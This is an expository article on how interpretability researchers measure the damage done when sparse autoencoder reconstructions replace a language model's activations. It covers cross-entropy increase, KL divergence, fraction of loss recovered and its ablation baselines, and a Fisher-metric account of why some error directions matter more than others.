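# Loss increase when dictionary reconstructions replace a language model's activations

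## Background: activations, sparse dictionaries and the splice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what neural networks compute and how, train SAEs in the hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket. Replacing the original state with the approximation while the language model runs is called a splice, and it usually makes the model's predictions of the next word worse. The loss increase is how much worse they get, and it has become a standard measure of how much of a model's computation an SAE captures.

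### From tokens to predictions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each one, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token into a vector, which has 512 entries in the small model Pythia-70M and can have tens of thousands in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. It computes the values of simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and maps them back to a vector of the original size.

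Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. If r is the vector for one token on entering a layer, then, in the form that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give,

m = r + attention output

r′ = m + MLP output

and r′ enters the next layer. The MLP computes its output from m. (In the Pythia models, a favourite of interpretability researchers, the two parts run in parallel and the MLP computes from r.) The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through a linear map, usually after a rescaling step, and writes to it by addition, and whatever one layer has written stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. The same holds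 for errors: one that enters the stream at layer 5 is still part of what layers 6, 7 and 8 read.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, called a site. The usual sites are a layer's residual stream, MLP output and attention output.

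### Comparing two sets of predictions

Cross-entropy is the loss that language models minimise in training. Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v after reading the first t tokens of a text, and let wₜ₊₁ be the token that in fact comes next. Over N predictions the cross-entropy is

H = −(1/N) Σₜ ln pₜ(wₜ₊₁)

and its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Some papers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power H. The cross-entropy increase of a splice is the value of H with the splice minus its value for the untouched model.

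Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution. With p for the original model's probabilities at one position and q for the spliced model's,

KL(p, q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over positions. The order of the two arguments matters, since exchanging them changes the value; the usual choice puts the original model first, as *SAEBench*-style evaluations do in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a paper on SAEs in compressed models.

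The KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy can differ at a single position. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the original model might assign probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the spliced model 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 0.027 nats, regardless of which token comes next. If the first token comes next, cross-entropy rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15 nats. If the second comes next, it falls by about 0.41 nats, because the spliced model gives that token a higher probability. Averaging the changes for all three tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities, gives exactly the KL divergence. Real text does not follow those probabilities exactly, so the average increase in cross-entropy can differ from the average KL divergence.

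### The sparse autoencoder

The obvious units for taking a network apart are its neurons, and they turn out to be poor ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue alike. One proposed cause is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, which works as long as only a few features are present at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its standard form has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

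f = ReLU( E(x − b) + c )

x̂ = D f + b

Here x is the activation, a vector with n entries. The encoder matrix E and the bias vectors b and c turn x into M numbers, with M usually much larger than n, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The resulting vector is f, and each of its entries is the value of one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results and b to get the reconstruction x̂. The set of directions is the dictionary.

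Training needs no labels. One runs the language model over a large body of text, saves the activations at a single site, and adjusts E, D, b and c so as to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x̂ − x. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 norm weighted by λ. The language model stays fixed throughout and serves only as a source of vectors. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the directions need a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every direction to match.

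Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents with a nonzero value per token, small. Because L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient, so training uses the L1 penalty instead. This penalty lowers latent values below those that would minimise the squared error, which makes the reconstruction systematically too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage, and their Gated SAE largely removes it by applying the penalty only to the decision about which latents are active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the K largest latents for each token. Because there are now many such variants, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, writes the common objective as the squared error plus an unspecified sparsity term.

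How well an SAE does on its own terms is a matter of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always answering with the mean. Many papers report 1 − FVU, the variance explained. Either way the number contains only the squared lengths of the errors, averaged over tokens. Two SAEs whose errors have the same lengths and point in entirely different directions get the same score.

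FVU falls as L0 rises. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the weight of the sparsity penalty and got a smooth curve between the two, with no bend to suggest a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break an activation into sparse parts. The loss increase from a splice also depends on L0 and tends towards zero with enough active latents, so it is hard to interpret when reported without L0.

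A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs an activation vector.

### One splice, step by step

The procedure takes two runs of the language model on the same text.

1. Run the untouched model and store its next-token probabilities at every position.
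2. Run it again up to the chosen site and take the activation x for each token.
3. Encode x into its latents f, then decode them into the reconstruction x̂.
4. Write x̂ back into the network where x was.
5. Run the remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, through to the probabilities.
6. Compare the two sets of probabilities by cross-entropy increase, KL divergence or both, and average over many texts.

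Step 4 amounts to adding the vector e = x̂ − x to the network's state. If the site is the residual stream, the next layer receives r + e where it would have received r. If the site is an MLP output, the addition rule of the transformer gives the same result, because the stream just after that MLP also differs from its normal value by exactly e. The two cases differ in what the SAE has had to approximate. At an MLP output it is the contribution of one component, and the rest of the stream passes through untouched. In the residual stream it is everything that the embedding and all the earlier layers have put there. (Lamsiyah and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign, as the original minus the reconstruction, and other papers do the same, which matters when one compares formulas.)

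Nothing else changes between the two runs, so any difference in the output comes from the error e. The error at one token can affect the prediction at that token. It can also worsen predictions several tokens later, because attention in the later layers reads from the residual streams of earlier tokens. The usual averages do not separate these two effects.

### Why the training objective is not enough

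Squared distance is a convenient target because it requires only the saved activations. However, researchers care about what those activations do in the rest of the model, which the objective doesn't measure. Training penalises an error of a given length equally whether the later layers ignore its direction or depend on it heavily. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, explains that training has to optimise proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy because nobody has a list of a language model's true internal features.

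Bricken and colleagues pointed out that their training did not use a direction's effects on the output, so those effects could serve as a check on what the SAE had learned. The splice applies this check to the dictionary as a whole. If the model performs almost as well on reconstructions as on its own activations, the dictionary has kept most of what the later layers use on that kind of text. The check is less independent for an end-to-end SAE, which is trained directly to preserve the output.

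There is a practical reason too. Many experiments change one latent and watch what happens to the model's behaviour. If the experimenter decodes the edited latents and writes the result into the network, the reconstruction error goes in along with the edit, and the measured effect mixes the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to add only the decoded change to the original activation:

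x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited latent vector. The part of x that the SAE missed then stays in place. That protects the experiment, but it also means that the model goes on using a component which the dictionary does not describe, and the loss increase of a plain splice is one way to estimate how much that component matters.

A small loss increase does not guarantee a good dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could store one direction for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without helping the researcher understand them. They regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but insufficient test.

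### Origins in 2023

Two papers published weeks apart in autumn 2023 brought SAEs into general use on language models, and both include a splice experiment. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile, a large public text collection, rose from 25 to 40. This is a loss increase of about 0.47 nats, from 3.22 to 3.69. They concluded that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in the layer, and suggested training future ones to minimise the change in the model's output.

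Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations from a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. For the dictionary they examined most closely, with 4,096 latents, the loss increase from the splice was 21% of the increase from setting all the MLP's activations to zero. This dictionary therefore recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The researchers urged considerable caution about these figures. They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain in recovered loss would require more latents than the one before.

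One group replaced a whole residual stream and reported the effect as perplexity, while the other replaced a single component and reported the effect as a share of that component's contribution. Converting either figure into the other requires the ablated model's loss.

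## Cross-entropy increase, KL divergence and the fraction of loss recovered

Researchers now measure the effect of a splice in three ways: the cross-entropy increase, the KL divergence and the fraction of loss recovered, which compares the cross-entropy increase with the increase caused by removing the activation altogether. All three usually rank an excellent dictionary above a poor one, but they can rank dictionaries of similar quality differently.

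### Predicting the text and matching the model

A splice can leave the loss exactly where it was and still change the model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, both models have a loss of ln 2, and the cross-entropy increase is zero. But the splice has swapped the probabilities of the other two tokens, and the KL divergence is

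0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.3 ln 4 ≈ 0.42 nats

The loss would have risen by 1.39 nats if the second token had come next, and fallen by 1.39 nats if the third had.

The general relation takes one more distribution. Let u(v) be the probability that text of this kind continues with token v after the given context. With p for the original model and q for the spliced one, as before, the expected cross-entropy increase is

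Σᵥ u(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

If u equals p, the sum is KL(p, q) and the two measures are equal. An experimenter can make u equal p by testing the splice on text sampled from the original model.

On human text u differs from p, and the same sum can be written as

KL(u, q) − KL(u, p)

The cross-entropy increase is thus the distance from the text to the spliced model minus the distance from the text to the original model. Nobody can measure either distance separately because u is unknown. The increase is negative when the splice brings the model closer to the text. It cannot be lower than −KL(u, p), where KL(u, p) is the distance from the text to the original model, so a splice can barely reduce the loss of a model that already predicts the text nearly as well as possible.

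KL divergence is a more direct measure than cross-entropy for someone who wants to know what a model computes. A dictionary that corrected some of the model's mistakes would score better on cross-entropy, even though it would be describing a slightly different model. Cross-entropy is the training loss, so it can be used to compare a spliced model with a smaller intact one.

### The fraction of loss recovered

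Write H₀ for the loss of the untouched model, H₁ for the loss with the splice and H₂ for the loss with the activation ablated, which means replaced by something that carries none of its information. The fraction of loss recovered is

R = (H₂ − H₁) / (H₂ − H₀) = 1 − (H₁ − H₀) / (H₂ − H₀)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that increases the loss as much as the ablation does scores 0. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. The denominator, H₂ − H₀, is the ablation gap, and it strongly affects the score, as three invented cases show.

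| Site and baseline | Untouched loss | Spliced loss | Ablated loss | Increase | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, zero vector | 2.00 | 3.00 | 13.00 | 1.00 | 91% |
| Residual stream, mean activation | 2.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| MLP output, zero vector | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.20 | 0.02 | 90% |

Splicing in a reconstruction at the MLP output raises the loss by a fiftieth as much as doing so in the residual stream, yet with the zero vector as baseline the two scores differ by only one percentage point. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, which makes the ablation gap so large that almost any reconstruction scores well. Zeroing one MLP removes a contribution the model can largely do without, so the gap is much smaller. With a gap of 11 nats, the loss can rise by 1.1 nats before the score drops below 90%, and a rise of 1.1 nats means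 that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen to a third of what it was.

This distortion also appears in published results. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as a control. At layer 1, splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.099 nats, and the fraction of loss recovered was 0.987. At layer 2 the loss rose by less, 0.075 nats, but the fraction recovered was lower, 0.983, because the ablation gap was smaller. Between layers 3 and 15, the loss increase grew more than fivefold, from 0.070 to 0.389 nats, while the fraction recovered fell only from 0.989 to 0.945.

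Multiplying 1 − R by the gap between H₀ and H₂ gives the loss increase in nats, so readers can calculate it when a paper reports both values beside its scores.

### What stands in for the activation

In the residual-stream example, changing the baseline from a zero vector to the mean activation lowers the score from 91% to 80%, even though the dictionary, the text and the spliced model's predictions stay the same. A third baseline, resampling, uses the activation that the model computed on some other text.

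Zero and mean ablation of a whole residual stream both destroy all the information in it. If every token's vector is the same, later layers can't tell one text from another, and the best they could do is predict tokens by their general frequency. The difference between a loss of 7 and a loss of 13 must therefore come from something other than lost information. Activations typically cluster around a mean that lies well away from the origin, so the zero vector never occurs in training. Most models also rescale the stream before each attention block and MLP reads it, so when the stream is almost empty, whatever the next few layers write is scaled up to the usual length. The resulting loss can be higher than that of a uniform guess, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A loss of 13 in such a model would mean that it was concentrating probability on wrong tokens.

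The mean baseline removes the differences between tokens' activations and keeps the constant part. This also matters for single components. If an MLP adds roughly the same vector at every token, later layers come to depend on that vector as they would on a bias, and zeroing the MLP's output removes it along with the token-specific contribution. The ablated loss then includes a penalty that has little to do with what the MLP computes about the text, and the dictionary gets credit for supplying a constant that a single bias vector could supply.

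Resampling keeps the activation within the normal range because the substitute is a vector the model produced on another text. That vector can lead the later layers to predict the continuation of the wrong text with some confidence, so the loss may exceed the loss under mean ablation. The loss also depends on which text supplied the substitute, so an experimenter has to average over many draws.

Recent papers use different baselines. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used zero ablation, as do Zeng and colleagues and Mendoza-Smith (2026) in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) use the mean baseline in *SharedSAE*, where they train one dictionary to serve four language models of about a billion parameters each.

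Two of these papers report scores for TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Llama-3.2, but we can't tell from the scores which SAE is better. Zeng and colleagues report 0.98 for an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 of the instruction-tuned version, and Ognev and colleagues report 0.937 for a TopK SAE trained on the base version. Mean ablation usually gives a smaller gap than zero ablation, so the same loss increase produces a lower score. The dictionaries also differ in size and number of active latents, and they were tested on different text.

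Ognev and colleagues usefully report KL divergence alongside the fraction of loss recovered. For the SAEs they trained on one model at a time, the recovered fractions were 0.974, 0.937, 0.971 and 0.970, and the respective KL divergences were 0.186, 0.399, 0.262 and 0.246 nats. Their shared dictionary was only slightly worse by the first measure, with the average fraction falling from 0.963 to 0.957, but the average KL divergence rose by about a fifth, from 0.274 to 0.330. The two measures also rank two earlier kinds of shared dictionary differently on the model OLMo-2, though the differences are small. The crosscoder recovered slightly more loss than SPARC (0.937 against 0.933) but had a higher KL divergence (0.569 against 0.522).

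Mendoza-Smith's main result is a ratio of two recovered fractions. His SAEs save storage by allowing each decoder direction only a few nonzero entries. With seven entries per direction on Qwen2.5-3B, the SAE needs 293 times fewer learned decoder values and retains 84% of the fraction of loss that an ordinary dense SAE recovers. Both fractions have the same denominator, so the untouched model's loss cancels out. The 84% therefore compares the sparse decoder with the dense one but doesn't measure how far either is from the original model. If the dense SAE recovered 95%, the sparse one would recover about 80%.

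Dividing the loss increase by the original model's loss avoids the need for ablation. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, call this ratio, (H₁ − H₀)/H₀, the cross-entropy added. In Pythia-1.4B, their TopK SAEs with 50 active latents added 7.6% at layer 12, 8.1% at layer 16 and 15.5% at layer 20. A variant that also stores one learned vector for each vocabulary token reduced these to 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The ratio requires no choice of ablation baseline, but it depends on how hard the text is to predict. An increase of 0.2 nats is 10% on text where the model's loss is 2 nats and 5% where it is 4.

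### The first token

Many evaluations put a marker at the start of every text. In many models, the activation at this first position is several times longer than at any other, and attention heads in later layers put much of their attention weight on it when no other position has useful information. An SAE that wasn't trained on such vectors will reconstruct them badly. Researchers commonly let the model read the marker but leave its activations out of the SAE's training data, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does.

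If the reconstruction is spliced in at the first position, its error reaches every later token through attention, and the measured loss increase can be far larger than the dictionary's errors on ordinary text would cause. Masking the first position means leaving its original activation in place. When every text opens with the same marker, that activation carries no information about the words that follow, because the first position attends only to itself and its activation is identical in every text. If the text begins directly with a real word, the original activation does carry information about the text.

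The ablated run also needs to keep the original activation at the first position. Zeroing it removes the vector that attention heads attend to by default, which tends to raise the ablated loss and with it the score. An evaluation that keeps this activation in the spliced run but zeroes it in the ablated run therefore inflates the dictionary's score through both runs. Whether the average loss includes the prediction made at the first position is a separate choice that matters much less, since it is one prediction in several hundred.

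### Loss measured in training compute

The size of a loss increase in nats does not directly show how serious it is. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. Scaling laws are smooth curves that relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. To express a loss increase in terms of compute, one can look up the spliced model's loss on the curve and read off how much compute would have been enough to reach it.

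If each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by s nats near the model's present level, then a splice that raises the loss by a small amount, ΔH nats, gives the model the loss it would have if trained with a fraction 10^(−ΔH/s) of the compute. With s = 0.3, increases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 nats correspond to 46%, 10% and 1% of the compute. If the ablation gap were 11 nats, the fraction of loss recovered would fall only from 99% to 95% over the same range.

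*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applies this translation to GPT-4. When reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The openly released SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, inserted one at a time, raised its loss from about 3.3 to just under 3.6 nats. On the Pile, Pythia-410M's loss is roughly 0.3 nats higher than that of Pythia-2.8B, which has seven times as many parameters. The comparison with Pythia is loose because the GPT-2 losses were measured on different text with a different tokenizer, and there is no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small to compare with directly. Both results are for SAEs from 2024 and are weak evidence about later ones.

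Comparing a spliced model with a smaller model that has the same loss requires a family of models trained alike at several sizes, and laboratories seldom publish the scaling curve for their largest models. The two models may also fail differently, since the spliced model keeps most of the large model's machinery. Some researchers doubt that the comparison matters for work that uses a dictionary to explain one narrow behaviour or to monitor for one kind of output. Others reply that a model presumably uses the same internal variables across many tasks. If a dictionary reconstructs the model well only on favourably chosen text, its latents may not be those variables, and explanations built on them may fail on new inputs.

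The same concern applies to KL divergence. Many of a large model's correct predictions are easy, so a heavily damaged GPT-4 might still predict common cases well enough to keep its KL divergence modest. Equal KL divergence in a small and a large model may therefore reflect different amounts of damage. Still, the compute equivalent has not become a standard part of evaluation. Chanin's 2026 list of measures to report by default includes squared error, explained variance, KL divergence and cross-entropy, but not the compute equivalent.

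### How reliably the measures separate dictionaries

The splice measures do well in Chanin's audit of *SAEBench*, which is mainly about other scores, such as how well a few latents can classify text. He recommends dropping two of those other scores. He trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b for 1.5 billion tokens each, saved them at 28 points during training, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each measure. The ratio compares the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with the variation from one saved version to the next, after removing the smooth trend of training. It was 14.2 for squared error, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for cross-entropy. The best of the other scores reached between 5.4 and 6.6, and several stayed below 2.

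These ratios apply to both the raw loss increase and the fraction of loss recovered. For a fixed model, site and text, H₀ and H₂ are constants, so the fraction is a linear function of the increase, and converting between them scales signal and noise by the same factor.

KL divergence is steadier than cross-entropy because it averages exactly over the possible next tokens. In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected loss increase is 0.42 nats, but the increase at a single position is 0, +1.39 or −1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If every position were like this one, averaging 5,000 of them would still leave a standard error of about 0.013 nats in the cross-entropy increase. Mendoza-Smith evaluates on 5,000 held-out tokens, where a difference of 0.01 nats between two dictionaries would be hard to trust, while Zeng and colleagues use 10 million.

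Chanin's easier test used four SAEs, two with 50 active latents per token and two with 100, which any measure of reconstruction should separate. His harder test used four variants of one architecture that differed in a single setting, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and the four reconstruction measures were among them. This is good evidence that a small difference in splice loss between similar SAEs can be real. He repeated evaluations with new random seeds only for other benchmarks, so the audit gives no figure for how much the cross-entropy score changes when the same SAE is run on a fresh sample of text. Reliably separating dictionaries also doesn't show that the measure ranks them correctly. For ordinary SAEs, a smaller loss increase tends to go with a closer match to the model, and the ranking is safe when it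 does, but there is now a case in which it doesn't.

### Scores above 1

A fraction of loss recovered above 1 means the spliced model predicts the text better than the untouched model. Zeng and colleagues report this for their main method, ScopeSAE, and say they know of no earlier report.

ScopeSAE chooses which layer to reconstruct for each token, from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whereas an ordinary SAE always reads the same layer. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to each layer's activation. The inner product of this gradient and the activation estimates how much the log-probability would drop if the activation were zero. ScopeSAE picks the layer with the largest estimate, reconstructs its activation with a TopK dictionary of 16,384 latents shared by all the layers, and puts the reconstruction back into that layer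 only. With 64 active latents, the loss fell by 0.20 nats, a loss-recovered score of 1.03 against zero ablation. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10 nats.

Loss also fell on three further models, and here too the fraction of loss recovered is a poor guide to the size of the change. A drop of 0.12 nats on Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.07, while a drop of 0.29 nats on Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.04. These figures imply ablation gaps of about 1.7 and 7 nats, respectively.

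The choice of layer is suspect because the rule uses the token that the model is supposed to predict. Such a rule can lower the loss without any real improvement in prediction. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the untouched model gives each a probability of 0.5. A splice at one layer changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and a splice at another layer changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. Neither change depends on the text. If the rule always picks the layer that gives the higher probability to the token that came next, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 nats every time. The formula for the expected increase no longer applies, because the probabilities used for the two tokens come from different distributions and add up to 1.2.

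Zeng and colleagues tested for this by repeating the whole procedure with the model's own most probable token in place of the true next token. The loss still fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 with the true token, and the spread across three training seeds was about 0.01. Access to the true next token therefore does not explain the effect. Choosing the layer by its outcome is not enough to lower the loss either. When they applied the original selection rule to ordinary SAEs trained separately at each layer, the loss rose by 0.081 nats, slightly less than the average of the nine layers (0.099) and slightly more than the best of them (0.070).

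The reduction does seem to depend on choosing the layer separately for each token, though. Smoothing the selection to favour layers with consistently high values over many batches shrank the reduction to 0.005 nats. A rule that turned out to pick layer 3 for every token raised the loss by 0.107.

The control with the model's own top token still uses some information from later in the network. That token is available only after the last layer, while the splice happens somewhere between layers 3 and 11. Choosing among these nine layers therefore carries a little information about the model's final answer back to an earlier stage, which no ordinary splice does. The results by token fit this reading. With the model's own token as the target, the loss fell by 0.469 nats where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.167 nats where it was wrong, as expected if the splice makes the model more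 confident in its existing top guess. The overall fall of 0.206 nats follows if that guess was right on about 59% of tokens.

Zeng and colleagues also describe the result as a sharpening of predictions that the model already supports. They attribute it to the sparse bottleneck, which they say discards the part of the activation that is irrelevant to the prediction. They found that the component along the gradient was typically larger in the reconstruction than in the original activation (median ratio 1.28), while the component at right angles to the gradient was typically smaller (0.87). Adding the missing right-angled part back raised the loss by 0.33 nats, which shows that this part had been hurting the loss on these texts, but not that a dictionary is needed to get the benefit. A useful comparison would be to sharpen the original model's predictions directly, by multiplying its logits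 by a constant, and measure how much of the 0.20 nats this recovers.

The untouched model may also have had unusual room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues give a loss of 3.78 nats for the spliced model in one experiment, which implies a loss near 3.98 for the untouched model if both figures come from the same text. Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, had a loss of 3.22 on the Pile in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment. The texts and tokenizers differ, but a model that predicts its text this poorly has more to gain from a change that happens to help. Zeng and colleagues offer the same explanation for their largest drop in loss, 1.15 nats on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

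Although ScopeSAE improves the loss, Zeng and colleagues report a KL divergence of 495 for it and 109 for the ordinary TopK SAE. These look like totals over sequences of 512 tokens, which would be about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. They attribute the high value to better prediction, since any shift towards the correct token is also a shift away from the original model. But the loss improved by only 0.20 nats, and on the tokens where the model's guess was wrong, the predictions moved away from both the original model and the text.

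They also froze the encoder and trained the decoder for another 20 million tokens with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07 nats, and the fraction of loss recovered dropped from 1.03 to 0.99. The retrained dictionary is better for anyone who wants it to account for the model's own predictions, even though it recovers a smaller fraction of the loss.

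## Why errors of equal length can do unequal harm

Two reconstruction errors of the same length can affect a model's predictions very differently, because the later layers respond strongly to some directions in activation space and hardly at all to others. For short errors, a second-order approximation estimates how much each direction matters.

### From the error to the KL divergence

Let x be the activation at one token and z the logits that the rest of the model computes from it for one prediction. Adding an error e to x changes the logits by some vector δ. If e is short,

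δ ≈ J e

where J is the Jacobian. It has one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each entry of the activation, and each of its numbers is the rate at which one logit changes with one entry. Using J amounts to treating all the later layers as a single linear map, which is accurate close to x.

The next step goes from logits to probabilities. Write A(z) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that ln p(v) = z(v) − A(z). Then

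KL(p, q) = A(z + δ) − A(z) − Σᵥ p(v) δ(v)

The gradient of A is p, so the last term cancels the first-order part of the difference. What remains is

KL(p, q) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, with F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, and δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore does not increase the loss, and changing the logit of a token with near-zero probability barely increases it. In the earlier example, where probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 became 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, half the variance is 0.024 nats and the exact KL divergence is 0.027 nats.

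Putting the two steps together gives

KL(p, q) ≈ ½ eᵀ G e, with G = Jᵀ F J

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, call G the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance between predictions back to an intermediate layer. G does not depend on the curvature of the later layers. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes* that the KL divergence is at its minimum when e is zero, so its gradient is zero there and G is exactly the matrix of its second derivatives at that point.

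G is a d × d matrix, where d is the number of entries in the activation (n in the SAE equations). It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the model is to changes along its eigenvector. An error of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ increases the loss by ½με² nats. No eigenvalue is negative, and G is different for every token.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tests the formula by making small changes to activations in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. Across 99 cases, the measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000.

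### Random errors and a dictionary's errors

An error of length ε in a uniformly random direction puts, on average, the same share of its squared length on every axis. Its expected KL divergence is

ε² tr(G) / (2d)

where the trace, tr(G), is the sum of the eigenvalues. An isotropic error thus meets the average sensitivity.

An SAE's errors favour some directions over others. Let S be their second-moment matrix, the average of e eᵀ, whose trace is their average squared length. Their expected KL divergence is ½ tr(GS), and it exceeds that of isotropic errors with the same average squared length when

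tr(GS) / tr(S) > tr(G) / d

The left side is the average sensitivity of the directions the errors occupy, weighted by the errors' squared length along each direction. The right side is the average sensitivity over all directions. For the left side to be larger, the errors must put more than an even share of their squared length on the sensitive directions. Even completely systematic errors are harmless if they all lie along one insensitive direction.

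Take d = 4, ε = 1 and G = diag(9, 1, 0, 0), a matrix with those sensitivities along the four axes.

| Error of length 1 | ½ eᵀ G e |
|---|---|
| All on the first axis | 4.50 |
| Half the squared length on the first axis, the rest spread evenly over the others | 2.33 |
| Isotropic, on average | 1.25 |
| All on the second axis | 0.50 |
| All on the third or fourth axis | 0 |

The second error does 87% more harm than a random error of the same length. If the numbers are in nats, they are too large for the approximation to hold, but dividing G by 100 would shrink them all without changing their ratios.

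The inequality uses a single G, so it describes one token. Over a whole text, a dictionary can also do extra harm by making its longest errors at the tokens where the model is most sensitive. A control that gives each token a random error of the same length as its reconstruction error removes this effect and leaves only the effect of direction.

The more unequal the eigenvalues of G are, the more an error's harm can exceed the isotropic average. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, whose activations have d = 768 entries, in 100 contexts at each of four layers. They report the participation ratio, (Σμ)²/Σμ², which is d when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. It ranged from about 6 at layer 3 to about 34. The most sensitive direction is always at least d divided by this ratio times as harmful as the isotropic average, which means more than 20 times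 as harmful at every layer and more than 100 times at layer 3. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, an entropy-based count gave only three to six effective directions out of 4,096, but it used an approximation that kept 50 directions, so it would miss a long tail of weak ones.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested the consequence in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*. They perturbed activations by equal lengths, either within the space of G's leading eigenvectors or at right angles to it. At almost every layer, perturbations within that space raised the KL divergence by orders of magnitude more, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The formula predicts a gap because they picked the directions by eigenvalue, so the informative result is the gap's size.

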